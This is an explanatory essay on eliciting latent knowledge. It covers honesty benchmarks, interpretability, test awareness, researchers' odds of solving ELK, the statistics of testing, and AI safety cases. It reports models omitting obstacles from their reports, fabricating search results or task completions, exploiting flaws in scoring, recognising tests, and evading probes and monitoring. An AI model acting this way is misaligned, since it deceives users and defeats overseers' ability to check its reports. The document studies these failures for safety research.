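Developers usually publish a *system card* with a major new model, describing the tests they ran before release. One of these tests is MASK, which Anthropic also used in its study of deliberately dishonest models. It checks whether a model under pressure will contradict a belief it states without pressure. According to Mashable's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), the model scored 91.7% on MASK, so it contradicted itself about one time in twelve.

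A human simulator could get a perfect score on MASK. It would answer a neutral question with what people believe, and MASK would record that answer as the model's own belief. If the model then gave the same answer under pressure, it would count as honest. MASK measures whether a model's answer stays the same, which is useful for finding models that change their answers under pressure from users, but it can't show that the first answer came from what the model knows.

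Anthropic defines honesty more broadly. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model should assert only what it believes, express suitable uncertainty, and avoid creating false impressions by omission or misleading framing. The notes report that Mythos Preview did better than any earlier Claude model on nearly every measure of honesty, but this comparison doesn't show how often it still misleads people.

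Omissions are closer to ELK than outright lies, because the person asking may not know that anything is missing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they knew about when they reported on their work. For example, an assistant might say that it has finished a program without mentioning a test it couldn't get to run. Nobody deliberately taught the models this, and both did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests.

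Anthropic also looks inside its models during these assessments. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) reports that Anthropic's alignment assessment included experiments with activation oracles, attribution graphs (which trace how parts of a network contribute to an output) and sparse autoencoders (which break activations down into features that people can try to label). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) also lists interpretability research among Anthropic's checks, along with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and outside testing.

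These readings can give investigators a lead, but they are too unreliable to show that a model is hiding nothing. Activation oracles recovered only a small part of what models knew about invented people. Casademunt and colleagues tried a sparse autoencoder on the censored models and found no evidence that it helped recover hidden facts. Most of its features just reflected the words that had activated them.

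Monitoring a model through its written reasoning also has limits. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less dependable for monitoring than its predecessor's, and stresses the need for auditing methods that don't rely on written reasoning.

All these measurements are harder to interpret if a model can tell it is being tested. Claude Opus 4.6 voiced suspicion of being tested less often than Opus 4.5 did, but Anthropic concluded, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, that it could often recognize a test without saying so. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. OpenAI saw more signs of such suspicion in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. A model with a 92% honesty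 rate in tests might therefore be more or less honest in real use.

### Whether anyone has observed a human simulator

None of these cases clearly shows a human simulator in ARC's sense. To show one, researchers would need a question on which the model represents the truth, the available evidence would mislead a person, and the model gives that person's answer. They would also have to exclude more ordinary explanations, which they could do by seeing what changes the answer:

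| Why the model gives a false answer | What should change the answer |
|---|---|
| It simulates a human observer | Changing the evidence that the observer would see |
| It flatters the user | Changing the opinion that the user expresses |
| Its developers trained it to censor a subject | Changing the subject, or disrupting the habit |
| It doesn't know | Teaching it the fact |

The censored models fit the third explanation best. A simulator of a well-informed person would have told the truth about Tiananmen Square. You could still call these models evaluation simulators in Friedl and colleagues' sense, with a censor as the evaluator. If training rewarded the official account, the reward departed from the truth predictably, as it did for the engineer who always overlooked one type of bug.

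But the model may simply have learned evasions that certain subjects trigger, without working out what a censor would think. The experiment with random chat favors this simpler account, since a few unrelated exchanges shouldn't have much effect on a model that works out the censor's view each time. Nobody has tested this directly, for instance by asking about a new event where the official position is predictable but wasn't in the training data.

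Failures on MASK look more like giving in to pressure than like the behavior of ARC's human simulator. A model that changes its answer when a user pushes is responding to the user's wishes, as were the models that agreed with wrong sums. The human simulator would give the misled observer's answer even to a user who expressed no opinion and wanted only the truth.

Models have also invented things that the user couldn't check. Casademunt and colleagues cite an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, which made up a report of its search results knowing that the user couldn't verify it, and OpenAI's o3, which claimed to have completed tasks it hadn't done. The Claude case is probably the closest to ARC's worry. Testers had planted fake search results, so there is little doubt about what the model read, and the user saw only its report. But anyone who read the same results would have known that the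 report was false, so a simulator of that reader would have reported the results correctly. The case therefore shows that a model can take advantage of a user's ignorance, but not that its answers come from predicting what people believe.

Cheating on tests is related, but it concerns what models do rather than what they report. The start-up Gray Swan measured how often models got high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A model that exploits flaws in the scoring resembles the SmartVault's search, which selects plans that look good on camera. Learning about the reporter would require asking the model afterwards whether it had done the task.

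The lack of a clear case is only weak evidence that human simulators are rare, because these tests again used questions whose answers the researchers could find out. A model in public use could pass every one of these tests and still report human beliefs on every question that people can't check.

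## How researchers' estimates of solvability have changed since 2021

The proofs and experiments do not settle whether a worst-case method exists, so for now any estimate of the odds depends on the judgment of people who have worked on the problem. Only a few of them have given a number.

### Even odds in 2021

Christiano and colleagues were optimistic in December 2021, even though they had an objection to every method they had considered. They disagreed among themselves about the odds and gave only Christiano's. He thought there was "perhaps a 50% chance" that ELK has a worst-case solution, and a 25% chance that major progress would qualitatively change their picture of the problem within a year. All three hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either toward a solution or toward a clear sense of why the problem is hard.

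The researchers had grown more optimistic as they worked. At first they thought the core of the problem was finding any loss function that favors the direct translator over the human simulator. Then several of their techniques seemed to deal with the simplest version of that difficulty, and they wrote that "it no longer seems clear whether there is any fundamental difficulty at all". They thought there might only be a lot of technical problems with particular approaches.

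They thought that if there was a fundamental difficulty, nobody had yet described a case that captured it cleanly. They would also have counted such a case as major progress, so Christiano's 25% forecast could have come true through evidence that the problem was harder to solve.

### A change of approach

In early 2022, ARC awarded $274,000 to contestants and published counterexamples to the main families of proposals. Later that year it released a paper on formalizing heuristic explanations, which it described as an open problem central to its approach to ELK.

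It's debatable whether Christiano's one-year forecast came true. ARC's picture of the problem had changed by the end of 2022, and it had mostly stopped looking for a penalty that would favor the direct translator. But it had replaced one open problem with another, and it had neither a solution nor a clear account of why ELK is hard. A failed forecast would be only weak evidence against Christiano's judgment, since he gave it a one-in-four chance of coming true.

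By October 2024, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had dropped most of the approaches in its original report. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* lists them as "alternatives that we are no longer pursuing", though ELK was still one of the main goals of ARC's plan. In late 2024, ARC wrote on its website that it expected to keep working on similar theoretical problems until it had grown enough to branch out or had become "more pessimistic about tractability". In 2026 ARC still describes its work as theoretical research on explaining neural networks, so it doesn't seem to have reached that point.

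### Odds on ARC's plan

In 2025, Matolcsi reported in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that people at ARC usually gave its ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success, but his own estimate was much lower. He had lost confidence while working there, mainly because he saw no way for an algorithm to decide which facts about a network need explaining. He noticed that his colleagues often put off their hardest questions until they had solved this problem, and he came to think the project would probably fail to solve it.

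He still saw a decent chance that the work would produce a useful practical technique, even if the plan itself failed. He also warned that he had never fully understood the thinking of Christiano and Mark Xu, who had the most complete view of the plan. Someone at ARC agreed that the plan was daunting but said it was still a promising target.

In *Returning to ARC*, a summer 2026 post about his return as executive director, Christiano estimated that ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. To do so, ARC would have to automatically and efficiently find explanations of trained models, including those trained on real-world data, and use them to answer questions about a model's behavior that nobody could answer by sampling.

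The plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that explaining what a network does is not much harder than training the network to do it, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. He still considers the plan worth pursuing, and estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

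Even if ARC achieved all of this, tampering that fools every investigator would remain a problem. Christiano says in a comment that ARC still has philosophical work to do on how to ask about the causes of what people observe. ARC hasn't spent much time on this recently, because he expects finding explanations at all to be the main bottleneck.

In the same post, he gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods for alignment and control will break down before broadly superhuman AI. A commenter objected that these methods don't even align current systems. Christiano answered that by "break down" he meant that developers could no longer use them to get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. A system could do competitive work and never try to take over, but still tell its owner what a person would believe about the diamond, so the other 70–80% isn't the chance that ELK will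 turn out to be easy in practice.

Other researchers' statements from 2026 are harder to turn into odds. Despite the title of their paper, Friedl and colleagues hope that empirical researchers will follow it with "theoretically well-grounded solution proposals for ELK", so they probably don't think they have ruled out every solution. In the safety argument for LawZero's Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues describe ELK as only partly mitigated.

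| Date | Who | Claim | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Christiano | ELK has a worst-case solution | Perhaps 50% |
| December 2021 | Christiano | Major progress will change ARC's picture of ELK within a year | 25% |
| December 2021 | Christiano and colleagues | By the end of 2022, ARC will have made significant progress on a solution or on why ELK is hard | "Optimistic" |
| 2025 | ARC, according to Matolcsi | ARC's ambitious plans will succeed | Usually 10–20% |
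| 2025 | Matolcsi | ARC's ambitious plans will succeed | Much lower than ARC's figure |
| June 2026 | Friedl and colleagues | Training that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce an evaluation simulator | Proved, under stated assumptions |
| 2026 | Bengio and colleagues | Scientist AI addresses ELK | Only in part |
| Summer 2026 | Christiano | All computational phenomena have good explanations | Very likely |
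| Summer 2026 | Christiano | Finding explanations for what networks do is tractable | Less than 50% |
| Summer 2026 | Christiano | ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals in time | About 10% |
| Summer 2026 | Christiano | Existing methods for alignment and control will break down before broadly superhuman AI | 20–30% |

### What moved the estimates

It's tempting to read the table as a fall from 50% to 10%, but Christiano could have given both figures on the same day. The 50% covers any method that anyone might ever find. The 10% is for one organization carrying out one plan before a deadline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that achieving ARC's goals did amount to solving ELK. If there is a 50% chance that a solution exists, a 50% chance that ARC's approach leads to it if it does, and a 40% chance that ARC then finishes in time, the chance of success is

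0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1.

The drop from 10–20% in 2025 to about 10% in 2026 may not mean much either. The earlier range is Matolcsi's summary of what several people thought, and they may not have had the same goals or deadline in mind.

The growing optimism of 2021 followed results, though these were ideas on paper that the breaker hadn't fully defeated. Matolcsi lost confidence even though nobody had refuted ARC's plan. After more than a year at ARC, he could see no real progress on the question he thought would decide it. The reason for ARC's change of approach in 2022 is less clear. The 2021 report had already suggested examining why a reporter's answers are consistent, the idea closest to ARC's later work, but it warned that this would probably run into long-standing philosophical problems. ARC's decision to pursue the idea anyway doesn't show whether it had become more or less hopeful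 about ELK.

By 2026 Christiano had become more specific, though not clearly more confident. In a comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, he writes that ARC has much clearer answers to most of Matolcsi's questions than it did a year earlier, and that these answers are bolder and easier to prove wrong. Some of this came after ARC learned to estimate the behavior of random networks without running them. Winer, also at ARC, writes that the public descriptions of the plan from 2024 and 2025 leave out much of what is now central to it.

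Christiano says in the comments on *Returning to ARC* that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks. He says it would be a huge milestone to explain the models in AlgZoo, ARC's collection of tiny networks that do tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. One commenter claimed to have calculated the exact accuracy of several of these models from their weights, including one with 432 parameters, but was keeping the code private.

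Christiano's post came out after the impossibility theorem and doesn't mention it. The theorem gave him little reason to change his odds, because it doesn't cover training that uses a model's internals, as ARC's would. He worries that when developers penalize bad behavior, models will keep seeking reward and just try harder to avoid the penalties, and he thinks experience with real systems over the last few years has only made this look more likely. That experience is relevant to whether existing methods will keep working, but much less to whether ELK has a worst-case solution.

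### What five years without a solution imply

Someone who started at 50% in 2021 should be less confident now, because a solution that exists might have turned up already. How much less depends on how hard people have looked. If a solution exists and researchers have a chance *p* of finding it each year, then after five years without one, the probability that it exists falls from 50% to

(1 − *p*)⁵ / [(1 − *p*)⁵ + 1].

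| Chance of finding an existing solution each year (invented) | Probability that one exists, after five years without it |
|---|---|
| 2% | 47% |
| 10% | 37% |
| 30% | 14% |

The small values of *p* seem more realistic because so few people have been looking for a solution. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in an overview of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work on that approach full time. Since late 2022, ARC has mostly worked on explanations rather than other ideas. Five years without a solution are therefore weaker evidence against solvability than they would be if many people had been working on the problem.

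### A handful of insiders

These estimates are weak evidence about whether ELK is solvable. Almost all the numbers come from Christiano, who helped to pose the problem and now runs the organization best known for working on it. The one range that doesn't come directly from him describes the views of people at ARC, which he may well have influenced. None of the figures comes from a survey of many researchers, so they don't measure what the field as a whole believes.

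The people who give estimates are also a selected group. Matolcsi thinks his former colleagues would work on something else if they were as pessimistic as he is. If so, ARC's average estimate will stay fairly high whatever happens, because people who lose hope leave. Both the 2021 report and *Returning to ARC* also invite readers to apply for jobs, so the people who wrote them had a reason to sound hopeful. That makes Christiano's 10% a little more credible, since it's a low number to put in a recruitment post.

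If ARC's plan fails, Christiano sees a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, or by about the summer of 2027. His 50% estimate from 2021 has no such date and is harder to check. A working method would show that he was right to take the possibility seriously, but if the plan fails, a solution could still exist somewhere ARC hasn't looked.

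## Whether experimental success can replace a worst-case solution

Developers are deploying capable systems without a method for eliciting latent knowledge that works in the worst case, so their evidence about whether these systems are honest has to come from tests. People who work on AI safety disagree about how much assurance good test results can give.

### Who expects to manage without one

Some researchers expect ELK to be easy in practice. Casademunt and colleagues came close to this view in 2026, suggesting that lie detection might be surprisingly easy, though detecting lies about well-documented history is a narrower task than ELK. Wang and colleagues, who raised the honesty of deliberately dishonest Claude models to 65%, were more cautious. They wrote that nobody yet knows whether such techniques are strong enough for practical use, but they hope for a "truth serum" that makes any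 model honest. Even if the honest version were less useful commercially, developers could keep it in-house to audit the original.

Others expect that systems weak enough to oversee will help people solve the problem before stronger ones arrive. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) gives a large role to AI systems that do alignment research. He separates "dangerous inputs", where an AI could successfully go rogue, from safe ones. His plan starts by getting the AI to follow instructions on safe inputs. The good behavior then has to carry over to dangerous inputs, where a failed test could be a disaster. The plan also needs the AI to be somewhat honest early on, because people have to trust its research. Trusting it is easier when they can check the results, as Anthropic could when its Claude instances improved weak-to-strong training.

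Some people doubt that theory will settle much without experiments. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that nobody can claim progress in alignment without being able to measure it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) defends *iterative deployment*, which means releasing systems in stages and learning from what goes wrong.

Christiano and colleagues grant that ELK may turn out to be easy and that weaker systems may help, but they don't want to depend on either. If they had a method that worked on every simple case they could think of, they would move on to messier systems, which they expect would eventually involve experiments.

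In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026), Austin Long doubts that developers can avoid the theory. Long is a PhD student with the safety-assurance researchers at the University of York, who study how to argue that a system is acceptably safe. He argues that anyone who applies their methods to a highly capable AI runs into unsolved questions about how agents work.

### What 3,000 clean tests leave open

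Suppose testers stage 3,000 independent cases of tampering, and the reporter reveals every one. If its true miss rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

At 95% confidence, the reporter could still miss up to 0.1% of tampering. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 3,000 tests can't show that.

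A miss rate of 0.1% sounds good until something searches through many plans. If the SmartVault considers 10,000 tampering plans and each independently has a 0.1% chance of getting past the reporter, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%.

On average, ten will. The table shows how this chance depends on the number of tests and the size of the search, assuming the miss rate is as high as the tests allow.

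| Clean tests | Highest miss rate at 95% confidence | 100 tampering plans | 10,000 tampering plans | 1,000,000 tampering plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 99.995% | Almost 100% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 9.5% | 99.995% |
| 30,000,000 | 0.00001% | 0.001% | 0.1% | 9.5% |

To keep the chance below 5%, the owner would need about 58 clean tests for every tampering plan in the search, or about 584,000 tests for 10,000 plans.

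The calculation assumes that the plans are independent of one another, and that the tests are too. If the 10,000 plans were all versions of one trick, they would succeed or fail together, and the chance that any got past the reporter could be as low as 0.1%. But if the 3,000 tests were 100 versions each of 30 tricks, and the reporter caught or missed all versions of a trick together, the tests would provide only as much evidence as 30 independent ones. The reporter could then be missing up to 9.5% of tricks.

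An experimenter could object that a reporter's honesty depends on how it works, not on luck with each plan, and that a few well-chosen tests might reveal how it works. Suppose the reporter is equally likely to be a direct translator, which would pass every test, or a simulator of someone who notices half of all staged tampering. The simulator has only a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 tests, so 20 clean results make the translator about a million times as likely as the simulator.

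This is a good reply, but it works only against simulators of people who are easy to fool. A simulator of someone who notices 99.9% of staged tampering would pass all 3,000 tests about 5% of the time, and a simulator of someone who knows every trick the testers know would pass any number of tests.

### When the search works against the reporter

The calculation also assumes that the search samples tampering plans as randomly as the testers do. A search that uses the reporter's answers to choose its next plan will concentrate on the reporter's mistakes. Suppose one tampering plan in 100,000 uses a trick that always fools the reporter. There is a 3% chance that 3,000 random tests include the trick, and about a 10% chance that a random search of 10,000 plans does. A search that gets feedback on whether it is getting closer might find the trick almost every time.

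Tests can also differ from real use because testers use less computation. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), an account by the research organization FAR.AI of a workshop it held that July, lists evaluations run with a fraction of the computation used in deployment, and probes that models learn to evade, among the field's weaknesses.

Models may behave differently if they recognize a test, but they don't always behave better. In one study, OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more in production than in comparable tests. Models that did better on the tests still tended to do better in production, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though they didn't give the right failure rates.

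Testers can narrow the gap by searching for failures themselves. OpenAI gives "auditor" agents a lot of computation to change a model's task and surroundings, watch its response and try again. These auditors have found models that fabricated replacement records without telling the user. If such an auditor finds no failures, that is better evidence than passing 3,000 random tests, provided the auditor searches at least as well as the deployed system. The auditor must also recognize false answers, which it can't do if the tampering would fool it too.

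### Living with a small error rate

The owner could limit the search. If it covered 50 tampering plans instead of 10,000, the chance that one gets past the reporter would fall to about 5%. The owner would have to show that a small search still protects the diamond and that the AI isn't searching internally before it proposes a plan. The limit could also make the system less competitive, and Christiano and colleagues worry that someone may then deploy a system without the limit.

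The risk of tampering also depends on how the vault chooses among approved plans and how many of those plans are honest. Suppose the reporter approves ten tampering plans and 1,000 honest plans that protect the diamond. If the vault picks one at random, the chance of tampering is about 1%. If it picks the plan with the best footage, it may well choose tampering, since faked footage can look perfect. And if the diamond is so hard to protect that only ten honest plans work, even a random choice leads to tampering half the time. The owner would therefore need evidence that successful honest plans are common compared with tampering plans that the reporter misses.

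Not training or selecting against the reporter also helps, though using it once as a filter can be fairly safe. Suppose developers have 100 models, ten of them deceptive, and a lie detector catches nine of those with no false alarms. Of the 91 models that pass, one is deceptive. But if 90 of the 100 were deceptive and the detector caught 81, nine of the 19 that passed would be deceptive. Repeatedly training models to satisfy the detector could raise the share of deceptive models in this way, because it rewards any change that avoids detection. It could also make the detector worse at catching the deceptive models that remain. Wang and colleagues leave open whether a lie detector would be robust enough to train against. Developers who keep the detector out of training would have to show that its results don't influence training indirectly, for example through staff who keep adjusting the training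 until the detector stops flagging models.

A second check could greatly reduce the error rate if it were independent. If each check misses 0.1% of tampering plans, both miss only one in a million, and the chance that at least one of 10,000 such plans gets past both is about 1%. If the second check misses half of what the first one misses, that chance rises to 99.3%. So the owner needs evidence about how often the checks fail together. To show directly that both miss no more than one plan in a million, testers would need about three million tests without a joint miss. Two reporters trained on labels from the same people probably share many mistakes, while a reporter and a physical barrier may share fewer.

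Developers can retest each new system. OpenAI warns that evidence about one generation may not be enough for the next, and that a stronger model may easily recognize a test that its predecessor did not. In one case, during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, OpenAI staff saw failures that the tests before deployment had missed. The company paused access and turned the incidents into new tests, and it reports that improving on those tests led to safer behavior in production.

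This is evidence for iterative deployment, but iterative deployment works only if somebody notices the failures. If tampering fools everyone, nobody will know there is a failure to build a test from. Anyone who relies on retesting has to show that failures become visible while they are still small, and that people will know the right answers when they test the stronger system. Christiano and colleagues chose the worst-case standard because they doubted that the warning would come in time.

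Finally, developers can ask for low risk instead of certainty. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it is probably infeasible to guarantee mathematically that an AI system is safe in the real world, and that developers should ideally establish a limit on the probability of catastrophe. This seems reasonable, but establishing even a modest limit by testing alone can take a very large number of tests. Suppose the vault runs one search a day, each search considers 10,000 tampering plans, and the owner accepts a 1% chance that any plan gets past the reporter in a year. The reporter's miss rate would have to be below about three in a billion, and showing this would take more than a billion tests without a miss. The owner would need some other reason to expect honesty, such as an argument about which reporters training tends to produce, or would have to make sure that one undetected plan can't do much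 damage.

### What worst-case research gives experimenters

Without a worst-case solution, ARC's counterexamples are still useful as a list of failures to test for. An experimenter who has only seen honest answers may not know what else could have produced them. Several of the cases on paper suggest an experiment:

- To catch a reporter that answers as soon as it knows what people will believe, rig the camera first and let something later decide whether the theft happens.
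- To catch a simulator of a better-informed person, have experts answer the same questions without knowing how the testers staged the theft, and check whether the reporter goes wrong where they do.
- To catch a reporter that maintains a consistent false story, change part of the predictor's internal state and check whether the answers change as they should.
- To catch a reporter that fails when the predictor acquires a new way of thinking, test again after any sudden gain in ability, not just at the end of training.

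None of these experiments would prove that a reporter is honest, but a failure would be informative, and the experimenter would know what to look for.

The research also provides methods to try. Christiano and colleagues wrote that nobody had thoroughly explored even some of the simplest approaches, and that these could help with practical work on current systems. Experimenters have since tried anomaly detectors and consistency checks, with mixed results. They could also measure how well a penalty works on a language model when theorists have already found a counterexample to it.

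Partial theoretical progress can help too. Astral Codex Ten describes ARC as trying to increase the number of pessimistic assumptions that must hold for a method to fail. If a method fails only when the predictor is huge, has a short description and uses concepts nobody can understand, developers can look for those features in their own system. For example, they might enlarge the predictor and measure how much the length of the shortest honest reporter they can find increases. An increase wouldn't prove that every honest reporter gets longer, but it would be a reason to stop relying on a penalty for length.

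### What safety cases ask about honesty

In other industries where failures can kill people, developers write a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. OpenAI has begun to do something similar. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

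According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the use of a finished model. Developers should set thresholds that block a run and track whether models recognize tests. They should also keep a model's written reasoning from automated graders, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade monitoring. This last recommendation applies the advice against training on a detector to written reasoning, which is one source of evidence about what a model is thinking.

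The guidelines also require people to look for flaws in the argument. Bu Shuqing's summary for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, says that someone from another team must write a dissent with an independent estimate of the risk, and that the training team must reply. Research leaders, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The company must also have a plan ready to pause the affected runs at once if a newly discovered problem might invalidate the case.

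Most of the evidence about honesty is about behavior. OpenAI tests whether a model hides or misrepresents obstacles that stopped it from completing a task. According to a Wall Street Journal passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken. Testers can check what a model says it did against a log of its actions, but the vault's owner has no such log of what happened to the diamond.

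By November, OpenAI was using safety cases and requiring stronger evidence of good behavior throughout training. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm during research, so it depends heavily on isolating models and restricting what they can do. OpenAI also thinks frontier training should take place without live internet access. These precautions make the safety argument depend less on the model's honesty, which is sensible while nobody can establish that honesty, but they will be harder to maintain once a model has to work outside the sandbox.

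Four outside organizations will assess parts of OpenAI's safety work. One of them is Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims it will examine:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
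- Reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

All four could be true of a system whose reporter is a human simulator. Such a reporter doesn't need to plan anything against its developers, so there may be no hostile reasoning to detect. Goodfire, another of the four organizations, will analyze models' internals during training runs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is closer to what ELK requires, but its purpose is to monitor and debug training, not to certify that a model reports everything it knows.

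Critics question whether documents like these should be called safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that safety cases for AI alignment fall short of established methods in safety assurance. Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's guidelines a good list to aim for, but doesn't think following all of them would be enough for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries that listing risks one by one gives no protection against a risk nobody listed.

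Even the established methods may not transfer well. Long explains that engineers usually argue that a system is safe under the conditions it was designed for, and leave out contrived situations. They also usually consider intended use and not attacks. The vault's owner can't safely ignore either, because a search for plans that look good can produce contrived situations and exploit the reporter's mistakes even when everybody uses the system as intended.
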